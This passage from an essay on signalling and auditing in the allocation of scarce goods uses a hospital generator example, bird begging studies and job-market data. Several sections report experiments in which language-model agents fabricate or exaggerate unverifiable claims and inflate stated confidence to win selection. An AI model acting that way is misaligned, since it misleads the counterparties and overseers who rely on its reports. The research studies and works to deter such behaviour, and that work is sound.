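Even the lowest-cost honest signal can leave both sides worse off than silence. Suppose half of all claimants have high need. A holder that hears nothing would hand over the generator every time, for an average gain of 1. If the holder instead waits for a signal that costs 3, it gives the generator only to claimants with high need, but the average gain falls to 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. The claimant's hospital also does worse, averaging 3 with signalling compared with 6 under silence. An operator should therefore consider both the cost of a signal and what the holder would do without it.

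Signals can still carry some information when their cost is too low to deter every lie. The philosophers Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman describe a hybrid equilibrium in which needy claimants always signal, less needy ones sometimes do, and the holder sometimes refuses.

In the hospital example, suppose asking lowers a claimant's payoff by 1. Claimants with low need then ask six times out of seven, as they do with a weak aversion to lying, so the holder is indifferent between agreeing and refusing. The holder agrees to a third of requests. At that rate, claimants with low need are indifferent between asking and not asking, since they lose 1 by asking and have a one-third chance of gaining 3.

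| Cost of asking | What claimants and holder do | Average gain per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both types ask, and the holder ignores them | 0 |
| 1 | Some claimants lie, and the holder agrees to a third of requests | −0.9 |
| 3 | Only claimants with high need ask, and the holder agrees | 0.3 |
| 6 | Only claimants with high need ask, and the holder agrees | −0.6 |
| More than 9 | Nobody asks | 0 |

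With an application fee of 1, claimants with high need each gain 2, but the hospitals as a group lose, because the generator does no more good than it would have done where it was and nine in ten claimants pay the fee. A small fee can therefore be worse than either no fee or a fee of 3.

Signalling that arises without a designer may nonetheless tend to be only partly honest. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated populations in which strategies spread when they do better than average. They ran 1,000 random versions of the Sir Philip Sidney game in which fully honest signalling was possible, each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. In almost half of these games, very few starting points led to honest signalling. When claimants had two signals, one of which reduced their payoff more than the other,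 populations reached the partly honest hybrid equilibrium far more often than the fully honest one.

Developers who keep whichever agents earn the most would set off a similar process. Learning agents don't necessarily discover signalling, though. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) let pairs of simple agents learn the game by trial and error over 500 rounds. In the three settings they examined most closely, the most common result was that the claimant never signalled, which happened in 46 to 83 percent of runs. But the claimant's need never changed within a run, so the holder could learn from its own payoffs, without a signal, whether giving was worthwhile.

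### Why honest claimants need not pay

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that signals are honest because they are a burden to send. The four conditions above don't establish this in general, because they assume that asking costs every claimant the same. If the cost can depend on the claimant's condition, it only has to deter those who would lie.

In the generator example, a hospital with low need wants the spare as a second machine in reserve. If any hospital that receives the spare must hand over its own backup, a hospital whose backup has failed loses nothing, while one whose backup works would still have one working generator and so has no reason to ask. Claims are then honest, honest claimants lose nothing, and the hospitals keep the whole 1.2. A hospital could still cheat by handing over an old machine it had already scrapped, so the holder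 would need to know which generator it was getting. Penalties that fall only on liars have the same effect, but they require someone to catch the liars.

Számadó, Czégel and Zachar proved that in Godfray's model, if the cost of begging can vary with the chick's condition, infinitely many cost schedules keep chicks honest, and under some of them certain honest chicks gain from begging itself. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extended this to a wide class of signalling games. Whether honesty is stable depends on what each type of signaller would gain or lose by sending a different signal, not on the cost an honest signaller bears in equilibrium.

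A laboratory game in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) supports this conclusion. In the game, 196 students in Budapest played senders of high or low quality, who tried to win 1,200 forints from receivers. The researchers varied whether a high-quality sender paid 100 forints to send the stronger signal, sent it free or earned 100 forints by sending it. Separately, they varied how much more the stronger signal cost than the weaker one. In one version, the difference was 1,500 forints for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality senders.

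This second variation affected honesty much more than the first. When only lying was expensive, senders were very honest, even if they earned money by signalling. But the prize was worth the same to both types, so the game tested signals of quality. It did not test how well people respond when the cost is equal and only the benefit differs, as it does for a claimant in need.

### Evidence from begging nestlings

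The longest record of attempts to measure the burden of signalling need comes from studies of begging chicks. Early studies found that begging uses little oxygen, and studies of growth gave mixed results. Experiments on five species did find that intense begging weakened chicks' immune responses. But the experimenters usually disturbed the hard-begging chicks more than the others, which may itself have caused stress, and they measured only one or two aspects of immunity.

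Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, designed an experiment to avoid both problems. They took 58 spotless starling chicks, two from each of 29 nests, into a laboratory and fed them hourly for two days. Both chicks in a pair heard the same recorded feeding call at the same time and got the same amount of food. The researchers fed one as soon as it opened its beak and made the other beg about half a minute longer. The chicks made to wait begged for an average of 34 seconds per trial, compared with 9 seconds for the others. Per hour, they begged for 1.7 times as long as chicks in wild nests.

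None of the 14 measures of health, which included weight, a stress hormone, immune function and oxidative damage, differed significantly between the groups. With 29 pairs and only two days, the experiment could have missed a small or delayed effect. It also did not test whether loud begging attracts predators or harms siblings. Still, the result counts against the view that begging does substantial physical harm to hungry chicks.

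Despite this result, a chick that begged just after eating might lose sleep or digest its food less well, while a hungry chick that begged would not. Full chicks don't beg voluntarily, so researchers have found it hard to measure how much false begging would harm them. The experiment therefore fits the theory that honesty depends on the cost of lying, but doesn't directly confirm it.

A second study of the same species, *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* (Redondo and Parejo-Pulido, 2026), measured how much parents can learn from begging, using film of 934 feedings in 24 wild broods. Chicks that had gone longer without food begged sooner and stretched higher. But the order in which chicks begged and how high they stretched together removed only 3 to 4 percent of the uncertainty about how long each had gone without food. Chicks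 with very different waiting times often adopted the same posture.

The researchers also tested two chicks from each of 25 nests in the laboratory, 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. The share of displays that reached the most intense posture rose from 19 to 36 to 48 percent. Chicks usually adopted their most intense posture at once and then relaxed, so the intermediate postures revealed little about intermediate hunger. Begging reliably distinguished only the hungriest chicks from the least hungry. In the wild, parents chose which chick to feed in about four seconds on average.

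So begging is honest on average but imprecise. A holder deciding how many hours of generator time to lend would learn little from such a coarse signal. A holder deciding only whether to move the generator could do better, if the signal separates the two levels of need that matter.

Caro, West and Griffin compared bird species in 2016 and found that begging tracked need less closely in species whose chicks compete with more siblings. They also reported that chicks were more honest when their parents were likely to breed together again, and attributed this to the chicks' closer relatedness to future siblings. In *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals* (2017), Bebbington and Kingma accepted the first finding but disputed the second. Parents that separate can each produce half-siblings, so separation need not reduce a chick's interest in sparing them. When Bebbington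 and Kingma counted only whether both parents were likely to survive, the effect disappeared across 63 species. The theory that relatedness makes begging more honest therefore lacks firm support in birds.

### Effort after language models

Institutions that give out help have long used forms, queues and personal letters to discourage people who don't need it much. The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that such ordeals can direct aid to the right people, even though the effort benefits nobody. Suppose a relief parcel is worth 30 and people must queue for an hour to get it. Someone who could earn 10 in that hour gains 20 by queuing, while someone who could earn 40 loses 10 and stays away. Like education in Spence's model, the queue works because it is less of a burden on the people it is meant to select.

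An AI agent can fill in a form or write a moving letter in seconds, so a request costs every claimant almost nothing, far less than the 3 that the generator case requires. The holder can't restore the cost by asking for more pages.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines how job applications changed as a signal once they took less effort to write. It covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. A language model scored each application in a large sample from 0 to 18 for how closely it fitted the job. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, workers who spent longer on an application scored higher and were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired.

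Employers responded by giving scores less weight. In the earlier period, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $25.67 less. In applications from late March 2024 onward, the equivalent was $14.85. Scores had become more spread out, so the decline per point was steeper, from about $9.20 to $3.30. Scores also no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the job successfully. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

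Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if written applications conveyed nothing. In their simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage once employers had little besides price to judge applicants by.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that after that AI tool launched in April 2023, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. The drop came within a month and was larger among experienced employers. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22 percent. This helps established workers and makes it harder for newcomers to get noticed.

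Both studies cover one platform and concern ability rather than need. But a plea for help is at least as easy to generate as a job application, and is harder for a holder to check afterward. If holders react as these employers did, they will turn to claimants' records and histories, and a hospital without either will have no way left to distinguish itself from other claimants.

A holder could demand computation instead of prose, such as the solution to a puzzle that keeps a processor busy for hours. Since anyone can rent processors, this amounts to a payment that nobody receives. The holder could also require human effort, such as having the hospital's medical director appear on a live video call. This still takes effort as long as the holder can tell the director from a generated likeness. A large hospital with spare managers will find it easier than a small one, whatever their needs.

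### Delay

Waiting burdens an agent's principal, though not the software itself. But when the hospitals decide where to place the generator, delay often screens out the wrong claimants. Suppose each hour of waiting does 2 units of harm to a hospital without a backup, because its patients are at risk, and 0.1 units to a hospital with a working backup. The holder would have to make claimants wait 30 hours to deter the less needy hospital, but the needy one would give up after four and a half, so any hospital still waiting after five hours has low need. A waiting period can work only if waiting harms both types about equally, or harms the needy less.

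In a sale, the buyer wants to show that its need is low, so the same difference in costs becomes useful. In the earlier sale, where the two sides split the gain evenly, a buyer with a value of 9 gains 4 by admitting that value and 7 by passing as a buyer with a value of 3.

Suppose the supplier sells at 5 immediately, and at 2 only after a delay that destroys 3/7 of the gain from the deal. A buyer with a value of 9 would get 7 × 4/7 = 4 by waiting, the same as by paying 5 at once, so it has no reason to pretend its value is 3. A buyer with a value of 3 won't pay 5, so it waits and gains 4/7 instead of 1. The expected loss from delay is 0.7 × 2 × 3/7 = 0.6, less than half of the 1.4 wasted when the supplier names a final price of 9.

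The supplier must keep to the delay. Once a buyer has begun to wait, both sides know its value is low, and both would gain by trading immediately. But if buyers expect the supplier to give in, those with a value of 9 will start waiting too. A supplier's agent that cannot shorten the delay may be better at keeping to it than a human salesperson.

The delay must also be long enough to matter to the buyer's principal. Letting a day pass reveals more about urgency than refusing many offers in a row. Those refusals reveal little because agents exchange offers so quickly and a principal can prompt its agent to act patient.

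### Payments and unequal wealth

A payment to the holder can separate claimants with high need from those with low need without wasting anything. If the second hospital must pay the first 3 for the generator, it has reason to ask only when its need is high. The first hospital receives whatever the second pays, so the average gain stays at 1.2. AI agents can also make payments easily, and a payment still costs their principals the full amount, even though software makes letters easier to write.

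This works if each dollar matters equally to every hospital. Suppose instead that a poor hospital must cancel treatments to raise money, so it loses 3 units of benefit for each $1,000, while a rich hospital loses only 0.5. The table shows the most each would pay for the generator.

| Hospital | With a need of 9 | With a need of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Rich | $18,000 | $6,000 |

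A rich hospital that only wants an extra generator in reserve will outbid a poor one whose backup has failed. No single price prevents this, because it takes at least $6,000 to deter the rich hospital, and the poor one can't justify paying more than $3,000. At $4,000, the generator moves from a hospital where it was worth 5 to a rich one where it is worth 3.

The holder could charge poor hospitals less than rich ones, for example $2,000 instead of $10,000, so that each price separates high need from low within its group. But the holder would have to know which hospitals are rich, and every claimant's agent would have a reason to claim that its hospital is poor. The holder could avoid this problem by giving every hospital an equal allowance of credits that can't be bought with money.

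## Checking claims and punishing false ones

Fining liars spares honest claimants from having to send a costly signal. But the holder pays for each audit, or check of a claim, and this uses up part of the benefit. The holder therefore wants to audit as few claims as it can while still being able to believe the rest.

### How often to check

Suppose a hospital with low need claims high need. If the holder doesn't audit the claim, the hospital gains g. If the holder does, it discovers the truth and keeps the generator, and the hospital pays a fine F. When the holder audits a share p of claims, the lie is worth (1 − p)g − pF on average. An honest hospital with low need gets nothing, so lying doesn't pay once

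p ≥ g/(g + F)

Here g is 3. If the fine is 12, the holder has to audit 3/15 of claims, or one in five. Only hospitals with high need then make claims, so the holder audits in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent of encounters. If each audit costs 1, the average gain is 1.2 − 0.06 = 1.14.

| Fine | Share of claims audited | Average gain per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.05 |
| 12 | 20% | 1.14 |
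| 27 | 10% | 1.17 |

Audits deter lying even without a fine if the holder checks every claim before handing over the generator, because a liar then gets nothing. If the audit comes later and the liar keeps the generator, a fine of 12 deters lying only if the holder audits at least one claim in four. Without a fine, even auditing every claim afterward would not deter lying.

In Virginia, a driver caught evading a toll must pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100, as Das, Yu and Zhang note in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026). At the full fee, a driver caught evading a $5 toll pays $105, so evasion saves no money on average once the chance of getting caught reaches one in 21.

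Larger claims need more frequent audits. Suppose the holder lends 1 to 5 units of generator time according to the stated need, and a liar keeps the loan but incurs a penalty of 10 if an audit exposes the lie. The model of Das and colleagues implies that the holder should audit 10 percent of claims of 2, 20 percent of claims of 3, and so on up to 40 percent of claims of 5. Every false claim is then worth 1 on average, the same amount a claimant with the lowest need gets by telling the truth.

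At exactly these rates, that claimant does equally well by lying or telling the truth. Das and colleagues assume that claimants then do whatever is worst for the holder, so the holder must audit slightly more often. An optimal rate may therefore not exist, though the holder can get as close to the optimum as it likes. The best policy may also allow some lies. Claimants with needs below some level lie under any fixed set of audit rates, and those above it tell the truth. Lowering that level further can require extra audits that cost more than they save.

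### The temptation to skip the audit

These figures are for a holder that commits to auditing before it hears any claims. If it decides afterward, it faces what game theorists call the inspection game. When every claim is honest, an audit finds nothing, so the holder saves 1 by skipping it. Hospitals with low need foresee this and start lying. But if they all lied, the holder would do best to audit every claim, and then none of them would lie.

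In equilibrium, both sides therefore act unpredictably. Their probabilities follow from five steps:

1. Let x be the probability that a hospital with low need lies. The holder then hears true claims in 0.3 of encounters and false ones in 0.7x.
2. Handing the generator over on a false claim loses 5 − 3 = 2. An audit prevents this loss and costs 1. The holder is therefore indifferent between auditing and trusting when half of all claims are false.
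3. Half are false when 0.7x = 0.3, so x is 3/7.
4. A hospital with low need is willing to lie only some of the time if lying and honesty pay the same, which requires the holder to audit one claim in five.
5. The holder hears a claim in 0.6 of encounters. Trusting it brings (4 − 2)/2 = 1 on average, and auditing it brings 4/2 − 1 = 1. The average gain per encounter is therefore 0.6.

The holder audits the same share of claims as before, yet nearly half of the benefit is lost. The fine doesn't appear in step 2 because it only moves benefit from one hospital to the other, and the holder's agent counts both equally. Raising the fine from 12 to 27 would halve the share of claims the holder audits, but hospitals with low need would therefore still lie 3/7 of the time, and the average gain would still be 0.6. With commitment, by contrast, Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty can never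 hurt the holder.

Lower audit costs do help a holder that can't commit. If an audit costs 0.5, hospitals with low need lie one time in seven and the average gain rises to 1. If an audit costs more than 4/3, the holder never audits and claims are worthless again.

The holder would also be more willing to audit if it could treat the fine as profit and ignore the other hospital's loss. With a fine of 12, hospitals with low need would then lie only about once in 30 opportunities, and the average gain would be 1.10. But an auditor that earns 12 from each lie it reports has a reason to make false accusations.

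AI agents have a better way to commit, which is to base the decision on a random number that neither side controls. Before the claimant states its need, each agent picks a number from 0 to 4 and sends the other a hash of it combined with a long random number, as in selective disclosure. After the claim, both reveal their numbers, and the holder audits if the sum is divisible by five. The chance of an audit is exactly one in five if either agent chose at random. If the claimant won't reveal its number, the holder audits automatically. A signed report from an outside auditor can show that the holder carried out the audit.

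### Several claimants and no fines

When several hospitals want the same generator, the holder can audit fewer claims by deciding in advance which hospital to favour. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, worked out the best rule for a holder that can check claims at a cost but can neither charge for the good nor impose fines, so the harshest penalty for lying is to get nothing.

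The holder names one favoured claimant and a threshold, then subtracts the cost of checking from each of the other claimants' stated needs. If all the results are below the threshold, the favoured claimant gets the good without a check. Otherwise, the holder does the same subtraction for the favoured claimant, checks whoever has the highest result, and hands over the good if that claim is true.

Suppose hospitals A and B each have a need between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, the holder has no use for the generator itself, and a check costs 1. The holder favours A. The threshold depends on how great B's need must be to make a check worthwhile. Giving A the generator unchecked yields 5 on average. If B's need is t, the larger of the two needs averages 5 + t²/20, so checking and giving the generator to the needier hospital yields that amount minus 1. The two options are equal when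 t² = 20, so t is about 4.47. Subtracting the cost of the check gives a threshold of about 3.47.

| A's need | B's need | What the holder does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Gives the generator to A unchecked |
| 6 | 8 | Checks B and gives it the generator |
| 9 | 6 | Checks A and gives it the generator |

Neither hospital can gain by lying. If B needs 4 but claims more, the holder checks B's claim and refuses to give B the generator. When B's claim is low, A gets the generator whatever it claims, and when B's claim is high, the holder checks A if A claims more.

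The rule yields an average benefit of 5.96 after the deduction for checks, compared with 5 for always giving the generator to A and 5.67 for always checking the higher claim. But because the rule saves on checking, B sometimes loses the generator to a hospital that needs it less, as the first row of the table shows.

Claimants benefit from being favoured, and one can become the favourite by being hard to check. If checking A cost 2 and checking B cost 1, the threshold would be 4.32 for favouring A and 3.47 for favouring B, so the holder should favour A. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that claimants therefore have an incentive to make themselves more costly to check if this would make them the favourite. A hospital could do so by spreading its records across incompatible systems.

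A holder that knows little about the claimants can avoid creating this incentive. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2022) studies a holder that knows only the range of each claimant's possible needs and wants the best worst-case result. It can favour the claimant whose lowest possible need is highest and use that lowest need as the threshold, regardless of what a check costs.

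Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, adapted the rule to situations like the original generator case, which has one claimant and a holder with its own use for the machine. With the hospitals' numbers, the holder should check every claim of high need, and the average gain is 0.9, as in the first table's row without a fine. Chen, Hu and Yang also found that a claimant does best if it knows its exact need when that need is below some cutoff, but otherwise knows only that its need is above the cutoff. Any information that is best for a single claimant in this sense is worst for the holder. Because a check can't reveal what the claimant hasn't found out, a hospital has another reason not to examine its backup generator too closely.

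### Lies that a check can miss

Real audits miss some lies. If an audit exposes a lie with probability d, the holder has to audit at least a fraction g/(d(g + F)) of claims. For a fine of 12 and a d of 0.5, that is two claims in five, and the average gain falls from 1.14 to 1.08. If d is below 0.2, auditing every claim won't deter lying at that fine, and the holder needs a larger one.

A large fine makes wrongful accusations more dangerous. Suppose 5 percent of audits of honest hospitals wrongly find a lie. With a fine of 12, the holder needs to audit a fifth of claims, so one honest claimant in 100 pays 12. With a fine of 1,000, the holder needs to audit only 0.3 percent of claims, so about one honest claimant in 6,700 pays 1,000. The average loss is similar, but the larger fine could close a hospital. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat,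 2026) also found that truthful reporting is much harder to secure when checks are noisy.

Sometimes a check reliably exposes certain lies and never exposes others. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies claimants whose possible statements depend on their true type. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) gives an example adapted from that work. Say there are three types of hospital. Type A can pass as B, B can pass as C, and C can pass as A, but a check exposes every other lie.

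Suppose the holder wants to help hospitals of type A or B but not C. If it gives a generator to every hospital that passes as A or B, type C will pass as A and get one too. So the holder must help only hospitals that pass as B. Type C can't do that, so the holder gets the result it wants, but only because type A falsely claims to be B.

This is unusual because rules under which everyone reports truthfully can normally achieve whatever other rules can. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof relies on this result, called the revelation principle. Green and Laffont showed that it still holds with partial checks if the possible lies chain together, meaning that if type A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, then A can also pass as C. In the example, A can't pass as C. If a holder in this position fined every literal falsehood, it would punish a hospital it wants to help.

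Ball and Kattwinkel also stress that anyone can fail a test on purpose. A holder can reward hospitals that pass a test of need, but a supplier can't offer a low price to buyers that fail such a test, because needy buyers would fail deliberately. The supplier has to find a test that buyers with low need pass more often than needy buyers do.

Even an imperfect test of this kind mostly benefits the supplier. In the sale of the spare generator, suppose that buyers with a value of 3 always pass, while a buyer with a value of 9 that claims a value of 3 fails with probability d. The supplier charges 3 to any buyer that passes and sells nothing to one that fails. A buyer with a value of 9 then gains 6(1 − d) on average by lying, so it will admit its value if the supplier charges it no more than 3 + 6d. When d is 0.5, that maximum price is 6, and the supplier gains 2.9 on average, compared with 2.4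 from a single price of 9. When d is 1, the supplier gains the whole 3.8.

### Models with a limited checking budget

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, February 2026) tested language models in MixTalk, a game that mixes checkable and uncheckable claims. The sender has 12 or 24 private facts, each with a value from 0 to 4. The receiver has tools that can check half of these facts, some of them unreliably. The sender wants the receiver to judge some facts correctly and to overestimate others.

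The sender chooses which facts to state, with a small deduction from its score for each, and adds a short persuasive message. The receiver may then make between two and eight checks, depending on the version, and also takes a deduction for each. Finally, the receiver estimates all the facts, including those the sender left out. If a fully reliable check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender loses its entire reward for that episode, and the deductions for its claims still apply.

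Mahmud and colleagues wrote five sets of rules for each of the two sizes and presented each set as a job application, a medical insurance claim and a used-car sale, making 30 variants. Five models played both roles against each other and against themselves. Each pairing played 90 episodes at each size. The table shows average results for the versions with 24 facts.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Receiver's accuracy | Cost of its checks |
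|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better senders tend to be worse receivers. The pattern holds for the first four models but not for GPT-4.1 mini, which did worst in both roles, and five models is a small sample. The last two columns also suggest a narrower explanation. All the receivers were about equally accurate, and their payoffs differed almost entirely because some spent more on checks. The good senders earned less as receivers because they spent too much on checks, not because they were gullible.

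That kind of mistake is easy to correct. The researchers worked out how often the most successful receiver in each episode had checked each kind of claim, and put these figures and a spending limit into Grok's prompt. In the larger games, Grok's checking costs fell by 18.7 percent and its payoff rose by 6.5 percent.

Most senders distorted uncheckable facts more than checkable ones. In the smaller games, for example, GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 for fabrication (false claims about checkable facts) and 0.21 for exaggeration (false claims about uncheckable facts). Kimi fabricated heavily, which worked in the smaller games, but receivers caught it more often in the larger ones. GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on both measures, although it left out more than half of the facts, weighted by importance. Its average payoff as a sender across both game sizes was 0.46, compared with 0.52 for the best senders, so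 selectively stating only true facts lowered its payoff little, if at all.

Leaving out facts worked partly because receivers didn't hold it against the sender. In the larger games, senders left out at least half of the facts by weight, and Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini as receivers estimated the missing facts at about their prior average. A receiver following the unraveling argument would have assumed worse, at least about facts that the sender wanted it to overestimate. But senders gave something up with each claim they made, so they could also have had an innocent reason to leave a fact out.

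To see what the checks contributed, the researchers reran the game between Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver under two other sets of rules. When they removed both the checks and the cost of making claims, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. Because both rules changed at once, the missing checks may not account for the whole increase. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, fabrication largely disappeared, but the sender left out more unfavorable facts. The receiver was most accurate with automatic checks and least accurate with none. This comparison used only one pair of models.

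### Whether audits deter AI agents

An audit that catches a lie helps the holder even if the claimant didn't expect the audit, but it can deter lying only if the claimant thinks ahead. Two experiments from 2026 gave differing evidence on whether language models do this.

In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) had a GPT-4.1 agent acting as a trader propose transactions to another acting as a risk manager. The trader could attach claims in a fixed format, for example that it was hedging rather than speculating or that the risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited a share of proposals and checked up to four claims in each.

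The risk manager approved more than 96 percent of borderline proposals with these claims and between 0 and 9 percent without them. All the borderline proposals complied with the limits, so approval was the right decision. The rules required the risk manager to reject most proposals that came without claims. In every setting, at most 1.2 percent of approvals went to proposals that broke the limits.

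Bańka and Chudziak attribute this partly to deterrence, but their numbers make that doubtful. In one setting, the trader gained 2 from an improper approval and lost 1 if an audit exposed it. By the deterrence condition, ignoring the small loss from writing the claims, the trader gains on average from lying unless the risk manager catches two lies in three. The risk manager audited only 30 percent of proposals, yet improper approvals stayed at 0.4 percent. Results in borderline cases were also just as good when the risk manager never audited. The trader seems to have reported fairly honestly for some other reason, perhaps its training or its prompt.

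Agents in the second experiment did exploit weak penalties. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which six agents reported how confident they were that their own contribution was relevant to a task, and a coordinator picked the two most confident. When the agents learned that being picked would be rewarded, they raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8 percent of those that could pass the cutoff by lying did so.

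The researchers then added a penalty equal to the square of the error in the stated confidence. The average exaggeration fell to 0.07, but 51.6 percent still crossed the cutoff. An agent that is 0.1 short of selection loses only 0.01 by exaggerating that much, and it gains the whole benefit of being picked. An agent asking a holder for an indivisible good has the same incentive to exaggerate, so a penalty based on the size of the lie is too small when a small lie changes the decision.

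Zhou and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, based on a 2011 scheme by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, subtracts the benefit of selection from each agent's payment and rewards only accuracy, which random audits measure. The second, their own, also pays selected agents when an audit finds their contribution relevant. It charges an agent that displaces another for the resulting loss, measured by the displaced agent's stated confidence. In both schemes, a platform that audits one report in ten multiplies the audit-based rewards by ten, which keeps the average incentive the same but makes individual payments vary more. In a test where the agents could look up their expected payoff for every possible report, the share crossing the cutoff was 75.3 percent with the simple penalty, 2.1 percent with the Boutilier-based scheme and 0.8 percent with the researchers' own.

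These agents reported their confidence rather than their need, and the platform knew exactly how much selection was worth to them. The holder of a generator rarely knows how much it is worth to a claimant. Still, the experiment suggests that agents respond to penalties when they can work out the consequences. An operator that relies on audits should therefore state the audit rate and the fine in terms the claimant's agent can use in its calculations.

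### Disputes over medical necessity

Health insurers generally pay for a treatment only if it is medically necessary, so a hospital that requests payment is also claiming that the patient needs the treatment. Mahmud and colleagues describe a market in which AI systems help write these claims for hospitals and screen them for insurers. They also cite a 2025 PBS NewsHour report about patients who use AI to contest refusals.

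In the insurance version of MixTalk, the receiver has tools to check the patient's eligibility, confirm that the clinical documents are complete and look for signs of duplicate billing. It has no tools to check how strong the medical necessity is, how urgent the treatment is or how severely the condition limits the patient. The larger version adds an account of hardship that the receiver has to judge almost entirely by how it sounds. The receiver therefore can't use tools to check the facts that bear most directly on need, and senders in the experiment exaggerated most about such facts.

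AI can make audits cheap enough for an insurer to screen every claim, but the screening must also be accurate. In the generator case, auditing one claim in five at a cost of 1 brings an average gain of 1.14. Suppose an AI tool could screen every claim for free and catch every lie, but wrongly rejected 10 percent of true claims. The average gain would be 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. Free screening is better than auditing one claim in five only if the tool wrongly rejects fewer than 5 percent of true claims.

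Insurers also differ from the hospital with the generator, whose agent counts both sides' benefit, because an insurer saves money whenever it refuses a claim, true or false. In June 2025, the U.S. agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, announced a trial called WISeR that creates a similar incentive for reviewers. From January 2026, technology companies were to use AI to help review requests for certain treatments in six states, in return for a share of the spending they prevented. This payment gives reviewers a reason to carry out audits, which solves the commitment problem, but it also rewards wrongful refusals.

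The trial's rules therefore require a licensed clinician to make the final decision to refuse. A California law in force since January 2025 similarly requires insurers to have licensed physicians or other qualified professionals, not software alone, decide medical necessity. These rules protect patients only if the clinician actually examines the case, which becomes harder to ensure as the number of claims grows.

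A hospital caught exaggerating often loses only the payment. For knowingly false claims on U.S. federal programs, the False Claims Act sets damages at three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. If a hospital keeps the money from an undetected false claim and pays back three times as much when caught, lying is no longer profitable once the government catches one false claim in three. The separate penalty lowers that threshold. But a hospital that overstated how urgent a treatment was can often say that its doctors judged the case differently.

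### Who pays for a false claim

Laws on misrepresentation already penalize negotiators, but mainly for false statements of fact. Under the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, for example, a party's stated intentions about an acceptable settlement are ordinarily not statements of material fact. "Our backup generator failed this morning" is a factual statement, while "We desperately need this" is much closer to bargaining talk. The law therefore deters false claims least where the holder also has the most trouble checking them.

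In common-law countries, someone who agreed to a contract because of a false statement of material fact can usually cancel it, even if the speaker believed the statement. To get damages for fraud, they must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. This test is hard to apply to an AI agent that misreads its own records, as many agents in the Vending-Bench simulation seem to have done. England's Misrepresentation Act 1967 avoids part of this problem by making a party whose false statement led to a contract pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Such a rule gives a hospital good reason to check what its agent says.

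Companies have tried to blame their software for false statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The tribunal handles small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and the case concerned customer service, not negotiation. But the tribunal's reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that a company uses to negotiate.

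Holding the principal liable also makes sense as a deterrent. An agent owns nothing it could lose to a fine, so the fine has to fall on someone who can change how the agent behaves. A principal that is liable for its agent's false claims has less reason to choose a dishonest agent or give it false information.

A principal can't pay a fine larger than its assets. If a nearly bankrupt hospital can pay only 1, the holder must audit three claims in four instead of one in five. The same is true of a solvent hospital that negotiates through an empty subsidiary, or one that can abandon its identity before the fine is due. The holder can require a deposit of 12 before it considers a claim and refund honest claimants, but a poor hospital may not be able to raise that much, however great its need.

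When penalties are weak, the holder may have to give claimants a reason to admit a low need. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) studied a holder that learns the truth only after handing over a prize and can then impose only a limited penalty. With many claimants, the best rule shortlists everyone whose stated need is above a threshold, adds a fraction of those below it, and draws the winner at random from the shortlist.

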